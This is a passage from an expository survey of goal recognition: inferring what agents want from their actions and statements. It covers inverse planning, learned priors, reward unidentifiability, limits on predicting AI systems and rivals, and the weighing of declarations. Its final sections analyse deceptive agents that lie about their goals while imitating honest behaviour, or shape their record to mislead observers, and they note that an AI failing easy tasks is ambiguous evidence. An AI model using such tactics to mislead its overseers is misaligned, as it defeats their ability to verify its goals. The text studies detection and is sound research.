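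The last column compares the collaborator type directly with the evidence, whereas the posterior only compares it with another type. By day 20, the direct comparison already gives Row good reason to doubt the list, which the posterior does not. Albrecht and colleagues developed a more general version of this check. Their program generates the actions that a type would have produced in the same situations, scores both these and the real actions, and rejects the type if the scores differ by more than chance would explain. An observer who has rejected every type can look for new ones or fall back on a cautious plan that limits the worst outcome.

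A longer list also helps. If Row had included the 40% type with a prior of only 1%, that type's probability would have passed 99% by day 50. With a prior of zero, it would have stayed at zero, since multiplying zero by anything gives zero.

An observer with a wrong list of types can still succeed. In one of Albrecht and colleagues' examples, an agent alternates between left and right, starting with left, and the observer's task is to make the same move as the agent once. With one list of two wrong types, the observer succeeds by the second move, because both types happen to predict that move correctly. If the only type on the list alternates starting with right, the observer makes the opposite move every time and never succeeds. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* reports experiments on a grid-based pursuit game in which an agent performed well without the true types on its list, as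 long as the list contained similar enough types.

### How people do it

People infer goals constantly, so their judgements are a natural comparison. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed that people infer someone's goal by assuming that the person plans approximately rationally, given what that person believes, and reasoning backwards from the actions. Their model, known as Bayesian inverse planning, does this with Bayes' rule. It resembles the cost-based methods, but it is meant to explain human judgement.

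Baker and colleagues showed people animations of agents moving through simple mazes and asked which goal the agent was pursuing. They compared the answers with the predictions of several models that made different assumptions about goals. The results supported the view that people infer goals in an approximately rational way. They also suggested that people are flexible about what a goal can be, and can allow for an agent changing its goal along the way.

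Allowing for a change of goal can reverse the observer's conclusion. Suppose an agent takes five steps towards B and then three towards A, and it is four times as likely to step towards its current goal as towards the other. An observer who assumes a fixed goal counts two more steps for B than for A, and gives A a probability of 0.06. A second observer assumes that before each new step there is a 10% chance that the agent picks its goal afresh, with A and B equally likely. This observer gives earlier steps less weight as new ones arrive, and ends up giving A a probability of 0.84. If the agent had declared A at the outset, the first observer would suspect a lie. The second would more likely conclude that the agent is heading for A now, whatever it was doing earlier.

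Later work has extended inverse planning beyond goals. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* cites studies in which such models closely matched people's inferences about beliefs, preferences, costs and habits. This match does not show that the models are accurate, because even a model that matched people perfectly would misread any kind of agent that people misread.

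### Recognising a goal from a failed attempt

Cost-based recognisers allow for detours, but they rule out an agent's actual goal if the agent has made it impossible to reach. No plan that fits the observations then reaches the goal, so the cost of reaching it is infinite. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* contrasts this with 18-month-old infants, who offer to help an adult after watching the adult's plan fail.

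Its example is a maze with coloured gems behind locked doors, where each key opens one door. An agent wants the blue gem and needs to collect two more keys to reach it, but it spends its first key on a door that brings it closer to the gem and gets stuck. The observer should still conclude that the agent wanted the blue gem, since it walked past the door to the red gem and opened a door on the way to the blue one.

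That conclusion follows from the model's assumption that the agent looks only a limited distance ahead. The agent draws a random search budget, the number of situations it will consider before acting. It searches until the budget runs out, follows a partial plan to a promising place, and plans again. With a small budget, opening the nearest door looks like progress because the agent stops searching before it discovers the missing keys.

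The observer runs this process in reverse, using a large set of hypotheses that each consist of a goal and a partial plan. After each move, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the move and drops those that have become very unlikely. It extends a plan only when the agent reaches the end of it or does something unexpected, which saves much planning. It occasionally brings back a discarded goal that the agent now seems to be approaching. In tests on several planning domains, the method was more accurate than an earlier Bayesian approach that infers an agent's rewards, and it often needed orders of magnitude less computation.

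Suppose one in five agents who want the blue gem would plan badly enough to waste the key on that door, while only one in fifty who want the red gem would open it. If the observer initially considers the two goals equally likely, seeing the agent waste the key raises the probability that it wants the blue gem to 0.91. An agent that had declared this goal would then seem honest but short-sighted.

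However, allowing for poor planning weakens the evidence. If agents who wanted the red gem also carelessly opened the wrong door one time in five, the same action would not help the observer infer the goal. As with $\beta$, the observer needs separate evidence of how well this agent plans, perhaps from tasks where its goal is clear.

### Agents with habits

An agent can depart from the observer's expectations even when it makes no planning errors. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) describes a person who leaves home for either a grocery shop to the north-east or a workplace to the south-east. Two routes to the shop take equally long, one going north first and the other east first. The person likes the park to the north and nearly always goes that way to the shop.

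The person now walks east. An observer who treats equally short routes as equally likely learns nothing from this, because a shortest route to either place can start eastwards. But if the observer knows that half the person's trips to work start eastwards and only a tenth of the trips to the shop do, the same step makes the workplace five times as likely as the shop. Such preferences are common. *A relevance model of human sparse communication in cooperation* notes that people tend to keep going in the direction in which they started, even when turning would be just as good.

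Elhadad and colleagues built a version of this situation on a nine-by-nine grid with two goals, and generated ten routes to each goal with a consistent preference built in. Their comparison method, GRAQL, learns good behaviour for each goal by trial and error and checks the agent's actions against it. Given the first 20% to 40% of a route, GRAQL did no better than guessing, scoring about 0.3 to 0.5 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

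GRAIL instead learns from demonstrations by agents whose goals are known. For each goal, it trains a policy (a rule for choosing actions) to imitate those demonstrations. It then picks the goal whose policy best matches the observed actions. Elhadad and colleagues tried three ways of training the policies, and all three scored a perfect 1 on the biased routes.

They also tested agents that turned needlessly on the spot before each action, and agents that took shortest paths without these turns. The table gives average F1 scores with six candidate goals. "Copying" trains the policy to reproduce the demonstrated actions directly. "Adversarial" trains it until a second network has difficulty telling its behaviour from the demonstrations.

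| Agent's behaviour | Share of route seen | GRAQL | GRAIL, copying | GRAIL, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless turns | 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Needless turns | 20% | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Needless turns | 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Shortest paths | 10% | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Shortest paths | 20% | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Shortest paths | 30% | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

GRAQL lost a lot of accuracy when the agents had a quirk that it didn't account for. Without such a quirk, it beat the copying version of GRAIL at every stage, and with only two or four goals it usually beat the adversarial version too. The scores varied considerably between tasks, so the smaller gaps in the table mean little. A third version of GRAIL, which also infers the agent's rewards, scored slightly below the adversarial one throughout.

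The perfect score on biased routes is best read as what an observer can achieve after learning exactly the right habit, because the researchers created the bias themselves and used it in both the demonstrations and the tests. The method needed little data or training time, since the copying version used just seven demonstrations per goal on the grid and about five seconds of training for each. But it works only if the agent keeps its habits afterwards.

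### Priors learned from past behaviour

Past episodes can also show which goals an agent tends to have. Gusmão, Pereira and Meneguzzi (2021), in *Inferring Agents Preferences as Priors for Probabilistic Goal Recognition*, run a landmark-based recogniser on a series of earlier episodes. Whenever the true goal is among the top-scoring goals, they add one to the count of every goal in that top group. With $C_G$ for the count of goal $G$ and $n$ for the number of candidate goals, the prior they used was

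$$P(G) = \frac{1 + C_G}{n + \sum_{G'} C_{G'}}$$

Because of the 1 in the numerator, a goal that has never come up still gets a prior above zero. No later evidence could raise a prior of zero.

Researchers tested a learned prior over goals on two kinds of simulated agent. One always had the same goal. The other pursued a favourite goal half the time and otherwise tended to choose goals similar to it. In Blocks World, with 10% of the actions visible, the recogniser received about one action per problem. Without the prior, it ranked the true goal first, or tied for first, in only 21.9% of cases. The prior raised this to 67.9% for the agent with one goal and 43.9% for the agent with a favourite.

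When the observer saw every action, the prior reduced accuracy for the agent with a favourite goal. In Blocks World, accuracy fell from 100% without a prior to 65.6% with one. Ties probably explain part of the drop. Without a prior, an average of 1.5 goals tied for first place, and a tie that included the true goal counted as correct. The prior broke those ties, sometimes in favour of the wrong goal.

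The recogniser's likelihoods are also rather weak, because it uses a goal's landmark score directly as the likelihood. If the agent has reached all the landmarks of one goal and three quarters of those of another, the likelihoods are 1 and 0.75. Priors of 0.2 and 0.3 then put the unfinished goal ahead, by 0.225 to 0.2. In the other three domains the recogniser stayed at 100% with all actions visible, so a learned prior does not always do this kind of damage.

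A strong prior can outweigh the current episode even when the likelihoods are sharper. In the open grid, with A to the east and B to the north, the formula gives A a prior of 1 in 100 if the agent has gone to B on all 98 earlier trips. When the observer sees the agent at (3,1), the cost differences at $\beta = 1$ favour A by about 55 to 1, but the prior favours B by 99 to 1, so the probability of A is only 0.36. One more step east, to (4,1), raises it to 0.80. If the agent had truthfully said that it was going to A this time, an observer relying on its record would have doubted the statement until the agent reached (4,1).

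An observer must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Masters and Vered point out that researchers who mention priors often leave it unclear whether to fix them at the start or update them after each observation. Either can work, but if the observer recalculates the likelihood from the whole path at every step, the prior must stay at its starting value. On the grid, two steps towards A favour it by 55 to 1. An observer who also carried the result of the first step forward as a new prior would get 403 to 1.

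If the observer is also a participant, its prior can have lasting effects even when the evidence soon corrects it. Albrecht and colleagues compared ten ways of setting priors in 78 two-player games, where the other player's true type was always among those the observer considered. The observer often identified that type within three to five rounds, yet the choice of prior still affected its payoffs much later. Different priors led the observer to make different opening moves, and the other player's responses to those moves changed the course of the game.

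An observer that learns from past behaviour also gives the agent a reason to manage its record. Gusmão, Pereira and Meneguzzi left for future work the case of an agent that pursues goals it doesn't want in order to distort the observer's prior. On the grid, that agent would have to make dozens of unwanted trips to B, which would be worthwhile only if one unexpected trip to A were valuable enough.

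## Why actions can leave the goal undetermined

An agent's actions may not show its goal, even if the agent isn't shaping its record to influence the observer, and the observer has sensible priors and a list of possible types that includes the true one. Plans for different goals can begin with the same steps, so sometimes the observer only needs to wait. Waiting doesn't help if two combinations of goal and reasoning would produce the same behaviour forever. It also may not help two rivals if each keeps adjusting to what the other predicts. Even with enough evidence, the observer may lack the computing time to work out the goal.

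### Goals that share their first steps

The agent starts again at (0,0) on the open grid, with candidate goals at (10,4) and (4,10), each 14 steps away. An agent with either goal can begin with four steps right and four steps up, in any order, without wasting a step. At (4,4) it has 6 steps left to each goal, so the cost difference is 6 − 14 = −8 for both, and the posterior equals the prior for any value of $\beta$. The ninth step is the first to change the posterior. If it is a step right to (5,4), it leaves 5 steps to the first goal and 7 to the second, which gives the first goal a probability of 0.88 with equal priors and $\beta = 1$.

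An agent heading for (10,4) could have revealed its goal sooner by walking straight to the right. On its fifth step it would reach (5,0), which is 9 steps from its own goal and 11 from the other. So of two honest and perfectly efficient agents with the same goal, one can reveal it at step 5 and the other at step 9, and the observer has no reason to distrust the one that reveals it later.

An observer who counts routes does slightly better. If agents choose at random among the shortest routes, 715 of the 1,001 routes to (10,4) start with a step right, against 286 of the 1,001 routes to (4,10). An agent heading for (10,4) is therefore 2.5 times as likely to step right first as one heading for (4,10). But a step up cancels this evidence, and at (4,4) the odds are even again.

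When the evidence fits two goals equally well, the correct answer is both. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (Meneguzzi, Pereira and colleagues, 2024) defines the solution to a recognition problem as a set of goals. A goal belongs to the set if some plan for it fits the observations and is no more wasteful, relative to the best plan for that goal, than the plan the agent followed. For an efficient agent on this grid, both goals are in the set after eight steps. After the ninth, a plan for (4,10) needs at least 16 steps instead of 14, so only (10,4) remains.

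More observations resolve this ambiguity once the agent does something that fits only some of the possible goals, but they may come too late, as they do for driver B on the motorway. One goal can also lie on the way to another. An agent going to (10,4) and one passing through it to (12,4) can look identical for 14 steps, and the observer can tell which it is when the agent stops at (10,4) or keeps walking.

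### Goals and rationality

An agent's behaviour depends on what it wants and on how it turns wants into actions, but an observer sees only the actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes the problem using three terms. A reward function $R$ gives a number to every action in every situation. A planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy $\pi$, which specifies the agent's behaviour in every situation. The observer has to work back from $\pi$ to a pair $(p, R)$ for which $p(R) = \pi$.

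They give the observer every advantage, since it knows the environment and already knows exactly what the agent would do in any situation. It still can't find the right pair, because too many pairs fit. Take an agent that always walks to A by a shortest route:

| How the agent chooses | What it wants | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best action for its goal | To reach A | Walks to A |
| Picks the worst action for its goal | To stay away from A | Walks to A |
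| Walks to A whatever it wants | Nothing in particular | Walks to A |

The second row works for any agent. If $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then $-p(-R) = p(R)$, because the two minus signs cancel. They cancel in every environment, so watching the agent for longer or in other places doesn't help.

Suppose the agent is equally likely to want A or B, and the observer thinks there is a probability $q$ that it always does the opposite of what would serve its goal. After the agent makes one trip to A, the probability that it wants A is $1 - q$, which is 99% if $q$ is 1% and 50% if $q$ is 50%. A thousand more trips to A would not change this probability.

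Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the upside-down agent, even though most people would dismiss it as contrived. They measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. Changing $(p, R)$ into $(-p, -R)$ only requires two minus signs, so their shortest programs have nearly the same length.

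Other degenerate pairs can be built from any pair that produces the behaviour. Running that pair's planner on its reward function gives $\pi$. One new pair has a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward is. Another has a reward function that gives 1 for doing what $\pi$ prescribes and 0 for anything else, and a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Either way, the program is only a few lines longer than the original, so these degenerate pairs are among the simplest that fit.

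This assumes a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one that can express those few steps briefly. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is the single character 0 and every other pair is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible account of a human is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it would have to specify, for instance, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The result about minus signs doesn't depend on this conjecture, so simplicity fails to separate $R$ from $-R$ even if the conjecture is false.

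How much this matters depends on the observer's purpose. An observer who only wants to predict the agent can use any row of the table, but one who wants to help needs the right one, because helping the second agent reach A would give it what it wants to avoid.

For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour when given that reward function. Any behaviour is therefore consistent with any declared goal, unless the observer assumes some limit on how badly the agent plans. If a contractor misses every deadline and says "I want to finish on time", a client can reject the statement only by assuming that someone who wanted to finish on time would have done better.

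### When the planner is known

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers reward functions from behaviour, have worked out how much ambiguity is left when the observer does know how the agent plans. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies three standard models of an agent. The first always acts optimally. The second is "Boltzmann-rational", which means it tends to choose better actions, and $\beta$ again sets how consistently it does so. The third maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

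An agent keeps pressing a button that opens a left door half the time and a right door the other half. The agent may value the left door at 10 and the right at 0, or the reverse, or both at 5. A press is worth 5 on average in each case, so an observer can't tell from the agent's behavior which values it holds. The observer can ignore the difference while this is the only button, but a new button that always opens the left door would be worth 10, 0 or 5, depending on those values. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that, under the standard models, this ambiguity does no harm if the observer uses the inferred reward in the environment where it was learned, but the reward is not guaranteed to carry over to a new one.

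Varied environments can supply what is missing. Suppose the observer can tell from the agent's eagerness how much a press is worth to it, and finds that this is 5 in the first room and 2 in a second room, where the button opens the left door only 20% of the time. Writing $l$ and $r$ for the values of the doors,

$$0.5\,l + 0.5\,r = 5, \qquad 0.2\,l + 0.8\,r = 2$$

which gives $l = 10$ and $r = 0$. A second room with the same odds as the first would only have repeated the first equation. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 proof along these lines. If the environments differ enough (technically, if their transition matrices are linearly independent), the inferred rewards do carry over, even when the observer can't identify them completely.

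Seeing agents in different groups can also matter. Someone who carries a friend's boxes may enjoy the exercise or care about the friend. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) shows that an observer who sees agents in only one group can't fully determine what each agent finds rewarding for itself, even if the observer knows how altruistic they are. When the observer sees them in several groups, not knowing how altruistic they are adds no further ambiguity.

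Some assumptions about the planner can also be tested. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) considers agents that weigh the benefit of information against the cost of attention. An agent's actions across several environments are consistent with this description exactly when a set of linear inequalities has a solution. The solutions give a range of possible utilities and attention costs instead of a single estimate. If no solution exists, the observer knows that the assumption was wrong.

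### When the model of the agent is wrong

Skalse and Abate also work out which mistaken assumptions about the agent still let an observer judge policies correctly. An observer who assumes Boltzmann-rationality can have the wrong $\beta$ and still correctly rank all possible policies by how well they serve the agent. The same observer can identify the best policies even if the agent isn't Boltzmann-rational, as long as it chooses the best actions most often in every situation. An observer who assumes perfect optimality has no similar guarantee if that assumption is wrong. These results assume the observer knows exactly how often the agent takes each action. With only a few observations, a wrong $\beta$ still distorts the probabilities the observer assigns to possible goals.

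Errors about the agent's patience are more dangerous. Suppose an agent likes one prize twice as much as another, but must wait ten days for it. If the agent discounts the future by 10% a day, the better prize is worth $2 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 0.70$ to it now, so it takes the lesser prize, worth 1. An observer who thinks the agent discounts by only 1% a day would expect it to wait for any prize worth more than 1.11, and so concludes that it hardly prefers the distant prize, if at all. If the agent had truthfully said that it liked that prize twice as much, the observer would think it was lying.

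Skalse and Abate prove that under all three standard models, a small error about discounting or about the effects of the agent's actions can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. These are worst cases, so they don't show how large the error usually is.

According to Pereira's *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020), most recognisers assume that their model of the world is complete and correct. Pereira lets the observer mark the preconditions and effects it is unsure of as possible, and adapts the landmark method to use these marks. In tests on models with some information removed, the adapted method was fast and accurate at most levels of incompleteness. But the observer still has to know where its model is uncertain, and the person in the last example was mistaken rather than unsure.

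### When the goal is known and the beliefs are not

Even an observer who knows an agent's goal for certain may be unable to predict what the agent will do next. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an AI system that maximises a known quantity and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where the observer watches it.

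In their example, the system chooses between two treatments. Treatment 0 succeeds for 40% of ordinary patients and treatment 1 for 60%, so the system prefers treatment 1. Two patients in five have good blood pressure, and the treatments work differently for them. Now suppose that every patient also takes a second drug that improves blood pressure. The system has seen how the treatments work for people whose blood pressure is naturally good, but not for people whose blood pressure is good because of the drug. At least two beliefs fit everything the observer has seen:

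| Patients and belief | Success of treatment 0 | Success of treatment 1 | System's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, either belief | 40% | 60% | Treatment 1 |
| Patients on the drug, first belief | 20% | 80% | Treatment 1 |
| Patients on the drug, second belief | 80% | 40% | Treatment 0 |

Observation narrows the possibilities. For patients on the drug, the system must believe that the advantage of treatment 1 is between −40 and +80 percentage points, rather than anywhere from −100 to +100. This range still doesn't rule out either choice. More records of ordinary patients wouldn't change that, however many there were, but watching the system treat patients on the drug would.

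Records from more similar conditions would also help the observer. Suppose 90% of ordinary patients had good blood pressure, and in that group treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time, as in the original example. By Bellot and colleagues' formula, the system would have to believe that treatment 1 was at least 35 percentage points better for patients on the drug, so the observer could rule out treatment 0. In unfamiliar conditions, however, an agent can still surprise the observer, even if it declared its goal truthfully and the observer confirmed it.

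### Players who try to predict each other

In the examples so far, the agent acts as it would if nobody were watching. But when two players each try to predict the other, one player's prediction can lead the other to act differently, which makes the prediction wrong.

*On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) illustrates this with matching pennies. Each day two players show heads or tails. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. The prizes are treats such as ice cream or a bag of chips, and neither player knows how much the other likes each one. If A expects B to play tails, A plays tails for certain. If B is good at predicting, B foresees this and plays heads, so A's prediction is wrong.

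The same thing happens with any pair of definite choices. Both players can predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random, with odds that the other knows. But a rational player chooses at random only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to them, given what the opponent is likely to do. The probability of such a tie is zero, because after any number of days there are only finitely many predictions the player could have reached, while the value of an ice cream can be any number in a continuous range.

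That argument covers players who care only about today's game. Foster and Young extend it to players who plan ahead, under these assumptions:

- The underlying game has two players with directly opposed interests, and in every equilibrium both of them use all their actions at random.
- Small random amounts change the payoffs once, before play begins, and each player learns only their own.
- The players are perfectly rational, value the future less than the present, and learn only from what they see each other do.

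With probability 1, at least one player then never learns to predict the other, whatever their initial beliefs and way of learning. The predictions are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time", though not necessarily every day, however long the game lasts. The theorem doesn't rule out goal recognition by an outsider who only watches, because the players' average behaviour may still show regular patterns.

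Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proves a related result for players who know each other's payoffs but not each other's strategies. Nachbar asks whether keeping an open mind is enough for players to meet Kalai and Lehrer's condition for accurate prediction, which is that their beliefs rule out nothing that can really happen.

In Nachbar's example, each player of matching pennies thinks that the other always plays heads, always plays tails, or tosses a fair coin. Each can learn to predict any of these strategies. But a good reply to them is to watch the first round and then exploit what it suggests, and none of the three strategies does that.

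Suppose both players open with heads. Each expects the other to play heads again, so A, who wants a match, stays with heads and B switches to tails. A has now seen B play heads and then tails, which only the coin-tosser on A's list could have produced. A therefore expects a fair coin and has no reason to change, so B can win every round from the second onwards. B's type is missing from A's list because both players replied sensibly to their own lists. Adding the watch-and-exploit strategy to the lists doesn't solve the problem, since the best reply to the longer list is more complicated again.

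Nachbar's theorem applies to lists of strategies that meet a condition called neutrality. Among other things, a neutral list treats both players alike, doesn't depend on the payoffs, and includes trivial variations of the strategies it contains. The theorem also requires that neither player has a choice that is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the other does. Under these conditions, if the players are impatient enough, no beliefs allow both of them to learn to predict every strategy on the list and also to find a best reply on it. In matching pennies and several other games, this is true however patient they are. Nachbar notes that learning may still succeed, since the theorem shows only that open-mindedness doesn't guarantee it.

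Norman (2022) replies in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that this requires players to predict too much. Some of the behaviour they would need to be able to learn makes no sense for the opponent either, such as sticking forever with a choice that leaves both players with nothing. If players only need to predict opponents who also act in their own interest, learning is possible in many coordination games, but the difficulty remains in games like matching pennies.

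So these results mainly concern rivals who have reason to stay unpredictable. Neither theorem covers Row and Column's research game, because Column does better with C whatever Row does. If Row doesn't know Column's preferences, watching Column for longer can help.

### The cost of working it out

An observer also has to compute what the evidence implies, which in the worst case is at least as hard as planning. Any problem that asks whether a plan exists for a goal $G$ can be turned into a recognition problem by making $G$ one of the observer's candidate goals. A recogniser that always ruled out goals that no plan can achieve would then also solve the planning problem. Checking whether a goal fits the observations isn't much harder than planning, because Ramírez and Geffner's marker facts turn the check into a planning problem that is only slightly larger.

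Planning can be extremely hard. A world described by 50 facts, each either true or false, has up to $2^{50}$ states, or about a million billion. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, so it is among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. Every known method takes exponentially long on some cases. Plans can also be very long. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs takes at least 1,048,575 moves. And if an agent might want any combination of 20 separate things, the observer has more than a million candidate goals.

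The problem becomes manageable when the world or the list of goals is small. A map of 100 by 100 cells has only 10,000 positions, and one search outwards from each goal finds the best route to it from every position. An observer can also simplify the actions by assuming that none of them undoes anything. It can then quickly check whether a goal is reachable, although it will sometimes conclude that an unreachable goal is reachable.

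Meneguzzi and colleagues instead simplify the plans by working out how many times each action must occur and ignoring the order. On the open grid, for example, a plan for (10,4) needs ten more steps right than left and four more up than down, so it takes at least 14 steps. If the observer has seen the agent step left once, the plan needs at least eleven steps right, and the minimum rises to 16.

A linear program can find such minimums efficiently, partly because it allows fractions of an action. Meneguzzi and colleagues prove that their estimates never exceed the true cost of a plan that fits the observations. The estimates can be too low, for example if the counts leave out a detour around a wall, and the observer may then rank the goals wrongly. Adding constraints never makes an estimate worse, but makes the program larger.

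### People seem to manage

People infer each other's goals all day, apparently without much trouble. This suggests that the worst cases of planning are rare in daily life, or that rough estimates are usually good enough. Neither explanation resolves the ambiguity when several goals share the same steps, because a person watching an agent at (4,4) has no more evidence than a program does.

Armstrong and Mindermann respond to this objection. Their theorem also applies to human observers, so if people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. One such assumption might be that someone who goes to the kitchen at every mealtime wants to eat rather than avoid food. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and suggest building a minimal set of them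 into programs that infer preferences. Their response seems right, so an observer watching people can often ignore the possibility of an upside-down agent.

However, agreement doesn't show that the shared assumptions are true. People often check a guess about someone's goal by asking them, but that doesn't help when the question is whether they answer honestly. The assumptions may also be less accurate for other kinds of agent. When a person makes an elementary mistake in a task they normally do well, observers may suspect that they weren't trying. An AI system can do expert work and then fail at something easy, so the same mistake is weaker evidence about what it was trying to do.

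## Weighing what an agent says against what it does

An observer who can't tell what an agent's goal is from its actions can ask the agent. The more likely an agent with a different goal would be to give the same answer, the weaker the answer is as evidence, and the same is true of actions.

### A declaration as one more observation

Suppose Row gives a probability of 0.8 to Column having the cooperative goal A, which means working on problem C, and 0.2 to Column having the rival goal B, which means working on D. Column declares A. Agents with goal A always say so, and agents with goal B say the same with probability $q$. After the declaration,

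$$P(A \mid \text{says A}) = \frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.2\,q}$$

Row then sees Column do something four times as likely under B as under A, such as spending a week on the literature for D.

| Row's probability for goal A | B-agents always say A ($q = 1$) | B-agents say A one time in ten ($q = 0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After the declaration | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| After the actions as well | 0.50 | 0.91 |

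In the assurance game, Row needs a probability above 0.52 to cooperate, so the same words and conduct lead Row to refuse in one case and cooperate in the other. Row doesn't need to know $q$ precisely, though, because the posterior after both pieces of evidence is $1/(1+q)$, which is above the threshold if $q$ is below about 0.91.

A declaration can be evidence against the goal it names. If only half of the agents with goal A declare it, while every agent with goal B claims to have goal A, hearing the claim lowers Row's probability for A from 0.80 to 0.67.

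Multiplying the two likelihoods assumes that, for a given goal, what an agent says tells Row nothing more about what it does. This often fails, because an agent that lies about its goal has a reason to act as if the lie were true. Suppose nine in ten B-agents say B and act accordingly, while the tenth says A and copies everything A-agents do. Once Column has said A, it can only be a B-agent if it is an imitator, and an imitator's actions carry no information. Row's estimate that Column's goal is A therefore stays at 0.98 however long Row watches. If all B-agents were imitators, the estimate would never pass 0.80. If Row used the habits of B-agents in general, an action that looked four times as likely under A would push the estimate above 0.99, which is overconfident. Row should instead use the likelihood of the action among B-agents that would have said A.

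### Speakers who want to be understood

The likelihoods are easier to work out when the speaker wants the observer to get the goal right. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, an assistant built for this case. In one problem, a person in a maze of locked doors asks for a red key when there are three. CLIPS works out which key the person means by combining the request with their movements, and infers that they are after the yellow gem.

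It assumes that the person has worked out a joint plan for both of them, is following their own part of it, and may describe a few of its steps aloud. For each candidate goal $g$, a planner finds such a plan. The program lists commands that someone with this plan might give, and a language model estimates how probable the person's actual sentence would be as a wording of each command. In simplified form, with $a$ for the person's actions and $u$ for the utterance,

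$$P(g \mid a, u) \propto P(g)\; P(a \mid \text{plan for } g)\; P(u \mid \text{plan for } g)$$

The assistant has to leave its own actions out of this calculation. Otherwise it might treat its own standing still as part of the person's plan and conclude that the person wants something that requires no help.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 maze problems with four gems and on 25 problems in a simulated household, such as setting a table. The results table gives the average probability that each version assigned to the true goal.

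| Evidence used | Maze | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and instructions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Instructions only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

In the maze, inferring the goal from actions alone was barely better than guessing among four gems, but actions helped a good deal once there was an instruction to interpret. One hundred human participants, who each judged 15 of the maze problems, gave the true goal an average probability of 0.67. Their judgements correlated at 0.93 with those of the full system, but at only 0.15 with those of the version that ignored language. The sizes of these gaps partly reflect the design of the problems. For example, the researchers allowed only one instruction per maze because more would have made the goal obvious.

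In *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) get the likelihood of an utterance more directly, by prompting a language model to play a person who wants $g$ and measuring how probable the user's sentence is in that role. "I'd like something sweet" is more probable from someone who wants cocoa than from someone who wants noodles. They also have the model play a person with no stated goal. If the sentence is most probable in that role, the program proposes new goals, which offers some protection when the list of candidate goals omits the true one.

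Both systems assume that speakers are sincere. CLIPS models every speaker as describing a real plan, so if someone who wanted the blue gem asked for a red key to mislead the assistant, CLIPS would treat the request as evidence for a goal that needs a red key.

### Speakers who may want to hinder

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that answers questions about what characters in a story believe and want, and that allows for hostile speakers. A language model proposes possible beliefs and goals and estimates the probabilities that connect them to the characters' behaviour. The program then combines these using Bayes' rule. The model is instructed to treat a statement as likely from a helpful speaker if it matches what the speaker believes, and as likely from a hindering speaker if it differs.

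Suppose Ann sees milk in the fridge and tells Bob that it is in the cupboard. If a helpful speaker would say this by mistake 5% of the time and a hindering speaker would say it 90% of the time, an observer who started at even odds would be about 95% sure that Ann is hindering Bob. But this depends on the observer knowing what Ann saw. If the observer thinks Ann is equally likely to believe the milk is in either place, a helpful Ann and a hindering Ann are equally likely to say "cupboard", and the observer learns nothing about her motive. The same ambiguity arises with the upside-down agent, whose reversed wants and reversed planning cancel out.

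An observer who hears an agent declare a goal is usually in a weaker position than one who can check a claim by looking, because the goal can't be seen. The observer can check the declaration only against the agent's other behaviour.

On MuMA-ToM, a set of 900 questions about interactions between agents in a household, AutoToM answered 81% correctly, against 64% for GPT-4o, the language model it ran on. On the questions about whether agents meant to help or hinder, AutoToM scored 77% and GPT-4o scored 57%. These results don't isolate the effect of the rule about utterances, since AutoToM also differs from GPT-4o in how it tracks beliefs.

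The rule describes a liar who is easy to see through, because a listener who knows that a speaker always says the opposite of the truth can reverse each statement. A rival who understands this will instead say whatever a friend would say.

### When cheap talk informs

For the same reason, Row can't treat $q$ as a fixed fact about B-agents. If Row cooperates with everyone who says A, and B-agents benefit from that, more of them will say A. An observer can sometimes measure $q$ from past behaviour, as researchers now do with promises made by language models, but the measurement may no longer be accurate if the benefit of lying changes.

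Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, describe an AI assistant that arranges its user's weekly schedule with other people, who may misstate their constraints to get better times. Anyone can say "I can only do Tuesday", whether or not it is true. One remedy they mention is to design rules under which people do best by telling the truth. Without such rules, the assistant has to consider what each person would gain from being believed.

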